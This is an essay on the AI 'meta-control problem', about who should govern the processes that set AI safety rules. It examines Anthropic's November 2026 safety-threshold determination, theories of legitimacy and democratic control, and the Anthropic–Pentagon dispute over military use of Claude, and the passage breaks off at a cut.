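# The AI meta-control problem: who should govern the processes that decide AI safety and ethics

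## From controlling AI to controlling those who decide what is safe

The control problem in artificial intelligence is the problem of making AI systems behave safely and as people intend. Researchers usually treat it as a technical matter of how to train a system, test it, and stop it when it goes wrong. But somebody has to decide what counts as going wrong. Companies set limits on what their models may do, regulators write rules, standards bodies draft definitions, and experts advise all of them. The meta-control problem is the question of who should steer these decision processes, and how. A decision process consists of the people, rules and steps through which a society or a company sets, interprets and changes a safety or ethics rule for AI.

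Controlling AI and controlling those who decide what is safe are separate problems, and one can be solved without the other. If engineers could make a model do exactly what its developer wanted, they would have solved most of the control problem, but the developer could still want the wrong thing, or want something good for its shareholders and bad for everyone else. Conversely, a regulator that everyone trusts is of little use if nobody knows how to make a model obey the regulator's rules. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and of the societies that govern it. The meta-control problem is the question of who makes those choices and by what procedure.

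### Five levels

Arguments about AI safety often slide between quite different objects. It helps to keep five of them apart:

1. The AI system's behaviour: what a model actually does, such as refusing to help someone design a pathogen.
2. The developer's tests and safeguards: the evaluations that measure what a model can do, and the filters, monitoring and security around it.
3. The rule or safety threshold: the level of capability or risk at which a developer's or regulator's stricter rules begin to apply.
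4. The people and procedure that set and interpret the rule.
5. Those who can change the procedure: directors, shareholders, legislators, courts, or anyone else who can replace the decision-makers or rewrite the steps they follow.

Work on the control problem deals with AI behaviour, tests and safeguards, and sometimes with where a threshold should lie. The meta-control problem is about who controls the people who write and interpret that threshold, since someone has to decide how it applies. It also covers whoever can change the procedure, because even a careful procedure gives little protection if someone can suspend it under pressure. Those who control these people may need controllers too, and so on. In practice, the chain tends to end either with bodies that can check one another, as courts, legislatures and voters do, or with someone whom nobody can check.

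### Anthropic's threshold decision of November 2026

A recent decision illustrates all five levels. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told prospective investors that it had met one of its own safety thresholds. The statement appeared in an amendment to its S-1, the registration document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing as saying that the company had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and expressly not on what it had observed in current ones.

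The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, offers two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five). The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. The rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

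A doubled rate means as much progress in one year as two ordinary years would bring. Suppose that in an ordinary year a developer triples the computing power it uses for training and its algorithms become three times as efficient. The combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a year at the doubled rate would need a gain of about 81 rather than 18. Anthropic also warns against confusing a doubled rate of progress with a doubling of researchers' productivity, since twice the input does not necessarily yield twice the progress.

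The issue was how much Claude contributed to Anthropic's own research; no model had done anything alarming. The day before the filing, Anthropic had judged in the technical report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the filing and the report can both be true, since the report is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

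The tests and safeguards are also Anthropic's. At this threshold, the company plans to log all critical AI-development activity and have AI search the logs for threats, including threats from its own staff and models. It also plans ambitious security research, and internal attacks on its safeguards that find more weaknesses than outsiders do through its bounty programmes. Anthropic set the last of these goals, did the work and judged it complete. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated attacking system, compared it with the bounty programmes it had run on its biological-weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September, and completed the goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

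Anthropic also wrote the threshold's wording, and rewrote it twice in 2026. The February version referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which could mean either faster progress in capabilities or more productive researchers. In April, Anthropic (2026) chose the first meaning, as it explained in its log of policy changes. In July, it decided that steady or slowing overall progress would not meet the threshold, even if that progress was still dramatically faster than it would be without AI, because the threshold should capture the onset of runaway self-improvement. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

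The July change narrowed the threshold, so Anthropic can hardly have made it to announce a crossing. The change can be read as postponing a crossing or as aiming the rule more precisely at the danger, and the text cannot settle which reading is right. Either way, whether the company had crossed the threshold could depend on a sentence it had revised four months earlier.

The policy uses the wording "if we determine" and does not name an officer or committee to decide whether the threshold has been met. It does create a Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The chief executive and this officer also make the final decision on whether the company's periodic risk reports are adequate. The policy does not require these two people to have made the November determination, though it is natural to guess that they did.

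The evidence is even harder to inspect. In its August risk report, Anthropic had put the acceleration below a factor of two, though METR, a nonprofit evaluator that reviewed the report, thought the public version understated it. On 2 November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and it met the threshold eight days later. Zinner observes that the filing does not specify the future models in question, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when, and that Anthropic withheld some of its forecasts from the public, saying they could help competitors. Outsiders therefore know Anthropic's conclusion but cannot see much of the evidence for it. In February, when Anthropic concluded that an earlier model had not crossed a predecessor of this threshold, it had already written that ruling the threshold out required assessments "more subjective than we would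 like".

Anthropic's obligations under the determination are open to interpretation. The company must obtain a full external review whenever a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. It also promises to delay development if necessary when it has or is about to have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. But the policy counts a model as highly capable if the company concludes that the model itself crosses the threshold, whereas in November Anthropic relied on an expected rate of progress. The text can be read either way on whether these duties now apply, and the person responsible for interpreting it works for Anthropic. The company told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

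Anthropic can also act without being obliged to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November the company announced it was holding back the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The delay was for six weeks, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), and Amodei said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January, where "we" means Anthropic, as it does in the policy.

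The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments to the policy, and the board of directors approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. Just before the share offering completes, a company belonging to the seven co-founders receives 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. The trust chooses its own new members, such as Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic announced. However, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the original filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

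Anthropic did not hide its power to revise its own policy. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, stressed that the company had always been able to do so, even though it was easy to get the impression that it had bound itself permanently (Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The policy seems best read as a record of what Anthropic currently intends, with procedures that make changes visible but leave the power to make them inside the company.

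### What control requires

Whether anyone controls such a process depends on what control means, and much of the literature on losing control of AI never defines the term. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Power over other things is not enough. In the paper's example, a farmer who cannot cook goes hungry even after a great harvest. A person, a group or a hierarchy of groups may set the goals, so the definition applies to institutions as well as to people operating machines.

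Chin and colleagues give four conditions for being in control, the first of which is the ability to set goals and reset them as circumstances change. A standards committee whose members cannot agree on what risk is acceptable fails this condition, as does a regulator that cannot update a definition the technology has made obsolete. Anthropic, which had five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, clearly meets it. But the more easily a company can reset its own goals, the less those goals bind it and the less control anyone else has over the company. Chin and colleagues allow for this because they treat control as always relative to somebody, so one group can have control in a situation where another has lost it.

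The next element is a working feedback loop, which has to sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. Anthropic told investors in early November that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", which Chin and colleagues list among the ways sensing fails. By the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already over. The words "observe or expect" are a sensible remedy because they let the company act on a forecast, although outsiders find a forecast harder to check than a measurement.

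An institution also needs what engineers call requisite variety, which means enough possible responses to deal with whatever gets in its way. A regulator that can only fine a company after the harm has happened has too few, and so does an advisory panel that can only publish advice. Anthropic can delay its own models but not those of its competitors, and it gives this as its reason for dropping, in February 2026, an earlier commitment to reduce its own risks to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It argues that if one developer pauses while the rest continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The argument is convenient for Anthropic, which is a reason to suspect its motive, but no single company, however well run, has enough responses to control a risk that many companies create.

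The last condition is that the aims of the parts agree well enough with the aims of the whole and with one another. In an institution, the parts include the safety team, the sales team, directors and investors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must by law balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of those it affects and its declared purpose, the responsible development of AI. Mowshowitz takes the core business plan in the filing to be recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, and reports that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. If so, the threshold triggers a warning when the business plan succeeds. Even sincere people would probably be somewhat reluctant to acknowledge that warning, which makes it interesting that Anthropic announced the crossing early, based on a forecast.

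These four conditions concern effectiveness. They do not establish legitimacy, the right to decide for others, because a company could meet all four while the people who bear the risk had no say.

### Earlier forms of the question

"Meta-control problem" is not a standard label, and the writers who shaped the question used other names for it. The higher-level controller in this problem is a group of people, whereas in what computer scientists call "meta-level control" it is software that decides how a program uses its own computation. A chess program, for example, decides whether to keep analysing a position or make its move.

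*Error-Correction for AI Safety* (Aliman, Elands and colleagues, 2020) presents an early form of the idea. It argues that nobody can predict how inventive a malicious designer of AI will be. Precautions will therefore sometimes fail, and governance must combine them with later corrections in a "socio-technological feedback-loop". This loop depends on institutions, and weak ones will not correct anything. The paper therefore makes the United Nations development goal of peace, justice and strong institutions a "meta-goal" for AI safety, meaning a goal that must be achieved to achieve the rest.

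The economist Anton Korinek distinguished direct control of AI from social control in *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*, a Brookings essay prompted by the 2021 leak of internal Facebook documents. Direct control means getting an AI system to do what its operator wants. Amazon lacked it over its recruitment software, which turned out to be biased against women. Social control means getting the system, and hence its operator's objectives, to fit the norms of society. Facebook's recommendation system was very good at holding users' attention, as the company wanted, but this harmed teenagers' mental health and public debate, and engineering the system to do it better would have increased the harm. Korinek proposed a new federal agency, an AI Control Council, with the power to audit and restrict advanced systems.

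That remedy assumes that the agency itself will act in society's interest. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, is less confident. The essay opens with a cartoon in which a superintelligent yogurt bargains its way to supreme power over the United States. Carvalho interprets the yogurt as the economic and political elite that AI will empower, though most viewers take it to be AI itself, and concludes that it matters not only whether humans control AI but "who controls those who control the AI". In Carvalho's scenario, governments exempt AI companies from ordinary law for the sake of growth and national rivalry, and the companies absorb much of the economy and become partners of the security state. An agency like Korinek's would then be supervising its own government's closest ally. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely catastrophe, not a forecast, so it is little evidence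 of how likely overseers are to fail, but it does explain why their failure could be as serious as a failure of the technology.

### Experts, the public and markets

Proposals for who should steer fall into three broad kinds. In *technocratic steering*, people chosen for their expertise make the decisions. An example is Korinek's council, modelled on the agencies that oversee aviation and nuclear power in the United States. Its specialists would decide which AI systems need oversight, demand assessments of their effects and order remedies. Expertise helps with technically difficult questions, such as whether AI progress has doubled for reasons that plausibly relate to automated research. But knowing what a model can do does not settle how much risk other people should bear from it. Korinek also raises the practical worry that private companies increasingly employ the vast majority of AI researchers,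 so the experts would come from the same small community as the firms they oversee.

*Democratic steering* is decision by the public, either directly, through elected representatives or through a mini-public, which is a group of citizens, usually drawn by lot, who learn about an issue, discuss it and give a judgement. Its supporters argue that people who will live with a risk should have a say in whether to take it. Critics usually object that the public is too slow and knows too little, and certainly no parliament could have kept up with a company whose statements about a threshold went from "may imminently meet" to "have met" in eight days. But a parliament can use delegation, in which a body with a mandate transfers a decision to another body. It can decide who judges each threshold and what they must publish, without judging the thresholds itself.

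Under *market steering*, the choices of buyers, investors, insurers and competing private firms determine the outcome. Customers can leave a developer they distrust, and insurers can charge a reckless one more. Korinek sees some use in this, and wants the council's findings public partly so that consumers, workers and investors can choose which companies to support. But he also thinks market pressure is much of what makes social control difficult, because it rewards the pursuit of profit at the expense of everything else. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its filing that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. If nobody can offer that insurance, premiums cannot restrain developers.

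Real processes mix the three. Specialists inside Anthropic wrote the threshold, and the company judged for itself that it had met it. The public learned of this from a document meant for investors; Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. That document exists because an elected Congress passed securities laws and left a commission of specialists to administer them. Anthropic does not defend this arrangement as ideal, and writes in the policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers, deciding which must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough.

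## What gives anyone the right to decide

In November 2026, Anthropic could judge for itself whether it had crossed its own safety threshold because it had the models, the data and the staff, and nobody could overrule it. That explains why its decision took effect, but not why anyone else should accept it. A company may generally run its research as it likes, but an accident with a dangerous model could kill people who have never bought anything from Anthropic or heard of its policy.

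### Power, authority, legitimacy, accountability and trust

Power is the ability to determine what happens to other people. A thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) and removes its safeguards has power over everyone the altered model could harm. The thief holds no office, has no right to do this, answers to nobody and has nobody's trust.

Authority is a recognised position from which a person or body gives instructions that others are supposed to follow. Suppose a military government appoints a national AI commissioner by decree but provides no staff, budget or anyone to report to. The commissioner has formal authority, but no company obeys and the public takes no notice. Philosophers often use the word more strictly. Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), uses it to mean the right to exercise power.

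The right to decide is close to legitimacy. A group of residents drawn by lot might study how their town's police should use face recognition and reach a careful verdict. Suppose the council never gave the group a formal role and ignores its verdict, most of the town has never heard of it, and its members answer to nobody afterwards. The group still has some legitimacy if fairly representing the people affected is what entitles a body to decide.

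Accountability is a duty to explain decisions to someone who can impose consequences. The political scientist Mark Bovens divides it into transparency, answerability and the possibility of sanctions (summarised in Rost, 2026, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*). An AI company could hold a compliance officer accountable for every release without giving the officer the power to stop any of them, and colleagues would probably see the officer as a scapegoat.

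Trust is a willingness to rely on someone without checking. Thousands of readers may accept an anonymous blogger's word on whether a new model is safe, though the blogger has no say in its release and loses nothing by being wrong.

People can easily mistake evidence of trust or transparency for evidence of legitimacy or accountability. A survey in which most people say they trust a company's safety team does not establish that the team has a right to decide for them. A published risk report adds little accountability if none of its readers can penalise the company.

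### A share for those affected

The most familiar democratic argument starts from the people on whom a decision falls. It has three premises:

1. Decisions about AI safety seriously affect people outside the body that makes them.
2. People whose interests a decision seriously affects have a claim to share in making it.
3. Sharing in a decision means having some influence over the outcome.

Together they imply that neither a company nor a regulator should decide alone.

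Exposure to a risk is already an effect, even if the harm never happens. People who live below a dam, for example, have an interest in its maintenance even if it never breaks. This answers a sceptic who objects to the claim about outsiders on the grounds that most of the effects are speculative, since nobody can name the people a badly chosen safety threshold would harm, and it may harm no one.

The step from being affected to having a claim is harder to defend. If a hospital buys one company's diagnostic system, employees of the losing bidder may lose their jobs, but hardly anyone thinks they should vote on the purchase. The natural reply is that only some interests count, such as life, health and basic liberties. The losing bidder had no right to the sale, whereas the people below the dam have a right not to drown. This seems correct, but the argument then needs a theory of which interests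 generate a claim, and people disagree about that too.

A conscientious expert could weigh everyone's interests without asking anyone, as parents do for infants. Defenders of giving people influence over decisions answer that decision-makers guess badly about other people's lives and are tempted to guess in their own favour. They add that being outvoted is different from never being asked. But infants and people not yet born cannot take part, so the argument supports at most giving them a representative, whom somebody else must choose.

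### Power that needs justifying

Lazar begins with power and asks what it is for, how it is used, and who holds it. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) illustrates the last question with a bail hearing, where the issue is why Magistrate Smith is entitled to set the conditions and Joe is not. Joe might set better conditions, and might even hold a fairer hearing, but that would not entitle him to hold it.

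By this reasoning, developers exercise power over people when they decide what AI systems will do. When someone uses power to govern and the stakes are high, good results are not enough. They must also follow proper procedures and be the right person to hold that power. The more an institution pervades people's lives, the more important it is that authority over it comes from those people.

In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Lazar takes governing to involve setting and enforcing rules, and in particular shaping power relations among the governed. A developer sets and enforces a rule when it makes its model refuse certain requests from every user, though it might object that it sells a product and governs nobody. A rule about who may research viruses is much more like government than a rule about swear words.

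Someone might ask why procedure should matter if the rule prevents a catastrophe. Lazar accepts that a sufficiently strong justification can, in theory, override the other objections. This is a large concession in AI safety, because a developer can nearly always say that a catastrophe is at stake. He still defends procedure because it limits the powerful. They may have power over each of us individually, but making them follow standards we have set gives us collective power over them. Procedure also requires them to act on clear rules that people know in advance.

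The demand that authority come from the people served also has exceptions. Lazar thinks the criteria vary with the institution, and procedure matters less for parents and for power based on trust. An AI developer could argue that its users trust it, but that argument is weaker because the technology also affects people who don't use it. In *Lecture I* (2024), Lazar asks on what basis AI companies could consider themselves democratically authorised to pursue something so disruptive, and treats whether to build such systems at all as a question for democratic societies. He does not think making each system well behaved would settle that question.

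### Authority as a service

On a very different view, the right to decide can come from being useful. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. Suppose a hospital manager who chooses medical AI systems avoids dangerous ones 70% of the time unaided, but would avoid them 90% of the time by following a regulator's list. The regulator then has authority over the manager, but not over a specialist who gets 95% right alone. A body can therefore have this kind of authority over some people and subjects but not others.

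The argument first assumes that people share reasons that the authority can serve. Hardly anyone has a reason to want an engineered pandemic. But if a new model might cure diseases and might also cause a disaster, a dying patient has more reason to accept the risk than a healthy twenty-year-old, and expertise can't remove that difference. A defender of Raz can limit the authority to serving shared reasons, but many of the difficult trade-offs would then fall outside its job.

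The next assumption is that people would do better by following the authority. They need not understand its reasoning, as Rost explains, but they must be able to judge its track record. Nobody has a track record of preventing AI catastrophes, since a decade without a catastrophe could be due to good judgement or good luck. The best substitute is probably a record on smaller matters, such as whether a body's forecasts about new models came true, though skill at frequent small problems may not carry over to rare large ones.

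Even a body with an excellent record may have no right to give orders. The philosopher David Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy". Raz answered this objection by restricting his account to matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Keeping pathogen designs out of circulation looks like such a matter, but how much risk a society should accept for faster growth looks much less like one. Whether experts do judge AI risks better is a separate, factual question.

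### Builders and the freedom to leave

Companies can argue that whoever builds a product may decide what it does and on what terms to offer it. On this view, because customers who dislike the terms can easily leave, the terms do not coerce anyone, and the builder needs nobody's permission to set them.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) treats the argument sympathetically. A supermarket that sells only vegan food does not coerce people who want meat, because they can shop elsewhere. Similarly, an AI assistant that refuses to order meat does not coerce them if they can easily use another assistant or buy the meat themselves. Its refusal could be coercive if that assistant were the standard way to shop.

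Companies in other industries have limited freedom to set their own terms. Makers of aircraft and medicines, for example, do not write all their own safety rules. An AI company can fairly reply that it is free to act until a legislature says otherwise, but that makes its right to decide provisional.

Switching to another AI can also be difficult or pointless, as when an employer chooses the system or every leading model refuses the same requests. Steingrüber and Baum suggest always keeping several differently aligned AIs available. This would work well for questions about eating meat, but badly for requests about pathogens. A rule against helping people make biological weapons protects the public only if the people it is meant to stop cannot switch to a more permissive model. Making such a model available would make the rule less coercive, but also useless.

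Above all, leaving helps only customers. A bystander harmed by someone using an AI system has no subscription to cancel. Courts can award compensation, but that is little use after a catastrophe, and relying on courts means relying on rules made by legislators and judges. Customers' freedom to leave gives companies a reasonable claim to decide their models' tone and many of their refusals, but almost no claim to decide on risks to everyone else.

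### Is there a case for democratising alignment?

Steingrüber and Baum separate the technical problem of making an AI system respect a constraint from the normative problem of choosing the constraint. They compare "epistocratic" answers to the normative problem, which defer to ethical theories or to experts in them, with democratic ones, in which the people affected decide. Common training techniques do not settle the choice. Some use human ratings of a model's answers and others use written principles, but experts or the public could supply either. So paying thousands of people to rate answers does not by itself make a model democratic.

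Some justifications for democracy are instrumental, meaning that they rest on the claim that democracy produces better results. One is that people may know what is good for them, or at least know it better than experts with biases of their own. Steingrüber and Baum want advocates of this view to show that public decisions would avoid bias, and to explain why people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests.

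A more mathematical defence uses Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to choose the correct option, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time, and with 101 such voters it is right about 98% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Real voters don't judge independently, because they read the same news and copy one another. Weaker versions of the theorem allow for some of this, but someone has to show that those versions fit AI alignment. Steingrüber and Baum add that the theorem could also support a panel of experts. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, and many people turn to democracy because they doubt that moral questions have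 one.

The non-instrumental justifications hold that imposing values on people is wrong even if it turns out well. Reasonable people disagree deeply about ethics, so nobody can simply prove that an AI system's constraints are correct. Democrats instead offer the political justification that the constraints are acceptable because the people living under them had a say. Steingrüber and Baum think the main danger is coercion by whoever sets the constraints, since an AI system usually restricts what people can do without commanding them to do anything. For their argument to succeed, democrats must establish four things.

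Advocates of democratic control must show that an AI system's constraints can coerce its users. Steingrüber and Baum find this plausible, since an abusive partner can coerce someone by restricting a bank account, but whether it happens depends on what alternatives users have. The advocates must also show that the coercion would be unjustified. This is awkward because they need to be fairly certain that coercion is wrong after professing deep moral uncertainty.

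They must then show that a democratic procedure would justify the coercion. Any such procedure contains moral assumptions, such as that votes should be equal, which some of the people affected may reject. Steingrüber and Baum call this the bootstrapping problem. A deeply divided public may also agree on so little that the resulting rules barely restrain an AI system.

Finally, democrats must show that experts could not solve the problem. Experts could keep alternatives available, or use a decision rule designed for moral uncertainty. One such rule weights each moral view by how likely it is to be correct. Suppose a developer gives 70% to the view that answering a certain request is mildly good (+1) and 30% to the view that it is seriously wrong (−5). The expected value is 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8, so the model should refuse. But the developer chose the percentages and the scale, and a user who disagrees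 with the refusal may well disagree with those too.

Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach may be enough alone, and favour combining expert judgement and public input, with safeguards against monopoly. They leave open who should handle which part.

In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the call for more people to be more involved in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He objects that wider participation does not answer a genuine demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, and takes time and money in ways that create new injustices. He also thinks it can produce moral oversights and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompted the call. He would rather democratize the administrative bodies that already govern.

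The duplication objection is persuasive where such bodies exist and make these decisions. It is weaker for a threshold that a company wrote, interpreted and revised itself, because there was no public decision to duplicate. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) describes eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but grants that people still disagree about what democratising AI means. Himmelreich objects to direct and broad participation, so someone could accept all his objections and still want a parliament to set the threshold.

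### Good rules that nobody else chose

Suppose a company's safety rules are the best available. They leave a 1% chance of disaster, while any rules a regulator or a citizens' assembly would write leave a 3% chance. Nobody outside the company helped choose the company's rules.

If the people affected should share in the decision, the company has no right to make it alone, but sharing it would triple the danger to those same people. On Lazar's approach, the rules are excellent in what they achieve but defective in who made them. A large enough benefit might override that defect, but Lazar gives no figure for how large. Raz's account comes closest to endorsing the company, since people would do better by following it. Even so, they would need some way of telling that the danger was 1%, and in real life the company usually supplies that figure. The freedom to leave would justify the rules only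 to customers with other options.

People have good reason to want the company to apply the better rules now, and also to want a say in whether it can replace those rules later. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose view Rost also summarises, holds that people are free only if no one has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that power is never used. By that standard, even an admirable company dominates the public if it can rewrite the rules whenever it likes.

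### A majority that endangers outsiders

Suppose a country votes on releasing a powerful model. The benefits would go mainly to its citizens, while the risks would fall mostly on foreigners and people not yet born. Turnout is high, the debate is honest, and 60% vote in favour.

If 100 million people voted, 60 million of them chose the release. The world has more than eight billion people, so those 60 million are less than 1% of the people alive who might bear the risk. Whether this was a majority decision depends on who is counted, and the referendum cannot settle that.

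This is the boundary problem. A vote cannot settle who gets to vote. The country could hold an earlier referendum on whether to include foreigners, but someone would have to decide who may vote in that one, and that decision would already include or exclude the foreigners. A third referendum would raise the same difficulty. This is an especially hard case of the bootstrapping problem, because fair voting rules cannot be applied until there is a list of voters.

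If everyone affected by a decision should have a say, it is hard to settle who votes beforehand, because who is affected depends partly on the result. If the country rejects the release, for example, it exposes no foreigner to the risk. Including everyone whom any possible result could affect solves this problem, but it gives most of the world a vote on most large decisions. Future people cannot vote under either rule, and some of them will exist only if the release goes ahead.

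An alternative is to give a vote to everyone a law binds. That would explain why citizens vote on their own taxes, but it would exclude foreigners from this referendum, however much danger they faced. Foreigners would have to rely on a separate principle against imposing serious risks on people without their agreement. That principle might require a treaty, or give other governments a veto over the gravest risks.

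The vote seems to give the government a strong claim to bind its own citizens, including the 40% who lost, but little claim to endanger anyone else. Raz's account supports this reading, since foreigners do not serve their own reasons better by deferring to an electorate that gains from putting them at risk. They also cannot escape the risk by moving to another country. Lazar's insistence that power be justified to those subject to it also favours the foreigners, but it is unclear which people an institution that spans countries should draw its authority from.

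### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense over limits on military use of Claude brought several of these claims before judges. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used the model. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance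 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Each side described its own claim as modest and its opponent's as a seizure of power. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Anthropic claimed the right to decide what its product was fit for. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, but it also appealed to its "deeply held values", so its claim was not purely technical. Pete Hegseth, the secretary, claimed the right to use the department's AI models for every lawful purpose. He accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations and said that the president and the American people would decide, "not unelected tech executives".

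The accusation had some basis. Emil Michael, an under secretary, stated that Anthropic had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policies.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would exclude it as a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. It had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology,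 and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The department formally designated it a supply chain risk in early March.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a prior hearing. It also held that the law in question concerned adversaries who might sabotage or subvert military systems, and said the department was free to choose another supplier. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute objected that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

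A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law on 25 September, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. This law, from 2018, defines risk more broadly. The two judges in the majority held that it covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had shown that it could not alter or shut down a model already in use. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes every new version through training and that the department cannot rely on old versions forever. It also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept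 the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged that the full court would probably grant it because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now the exclusion under the 2018 law stands, but the designation under the older law does not. Meanwhile, parts of the government have kept working with Anthropic. The National Security Agency and NASA began using its Mythos model in the spring, according to news reports that the California court cited.

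The judges ruled only on what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms. That leaves open who should set the limits on military AI, and philosophical arguments support different answers.

If those affected should share in the decision, the strongest claims belong to Americans the government might watch and people an autonomous weapon might kill. An elected government can represent those Americans better than a company can, and neither represents people abroad. This favours a law passed by Congress over a contract clause or a secretary's memorandum, but it leaves open what a supplier should do when Congress has not acted.

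By Lazar's test, the government had the better claim to decide but, if the California court is correct, used its power in the wrong way. A power to exclude any contractor regardless of motive is also hard to reconcile with his demand for clear rules that people know in advance. His test cannot determine what the limits themselves should be without some further view about war and privacy.

Under Raz's account, who should decide would depend on the subject. Amodei took a similar approach in a January email to Michael, deferring to the department on operations and basing the limits on how Anthropic's models behave. A commander would have good reason to heed Anthropic's warning that Claude cannot select targets reliably, although the department also tests each model and may know more about its own uses. But even if Claude could carry out mass surveillance perfectly, neither Anthropic's engineers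 nor the department's officers would have special expertise in whether Americans should live under it.

Anthropic's case is strongest on the freedom to leave. Hegseth himself said the department had "many other vendors to choose from", so the limits bound it only while it wanted Claude. For the same reason, Anthropic's refusal could not protect anyone from surveillance that another company was willing to support. The department tried to cut Anthropic off from private firms with military contracts, and a compulsory order would have taken away Anthropic's freedom to refuse. Anthropic's position would be weaker if every capable supplier insisted on the same two limits, because the companies would then jointly hold the veto that Hegseth complained of. The argument does not establish how many alternatives a government needs before a supplier's refusal stops being a veto.

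## Letting experts decide

On Raz's account, a body has authority over people who would do better by following it than by relying on their own judgement. Supporters of technocratic steering think AI specialists stand in that position towards everyone else, at least on questions of safety. Their argument needs five premises:

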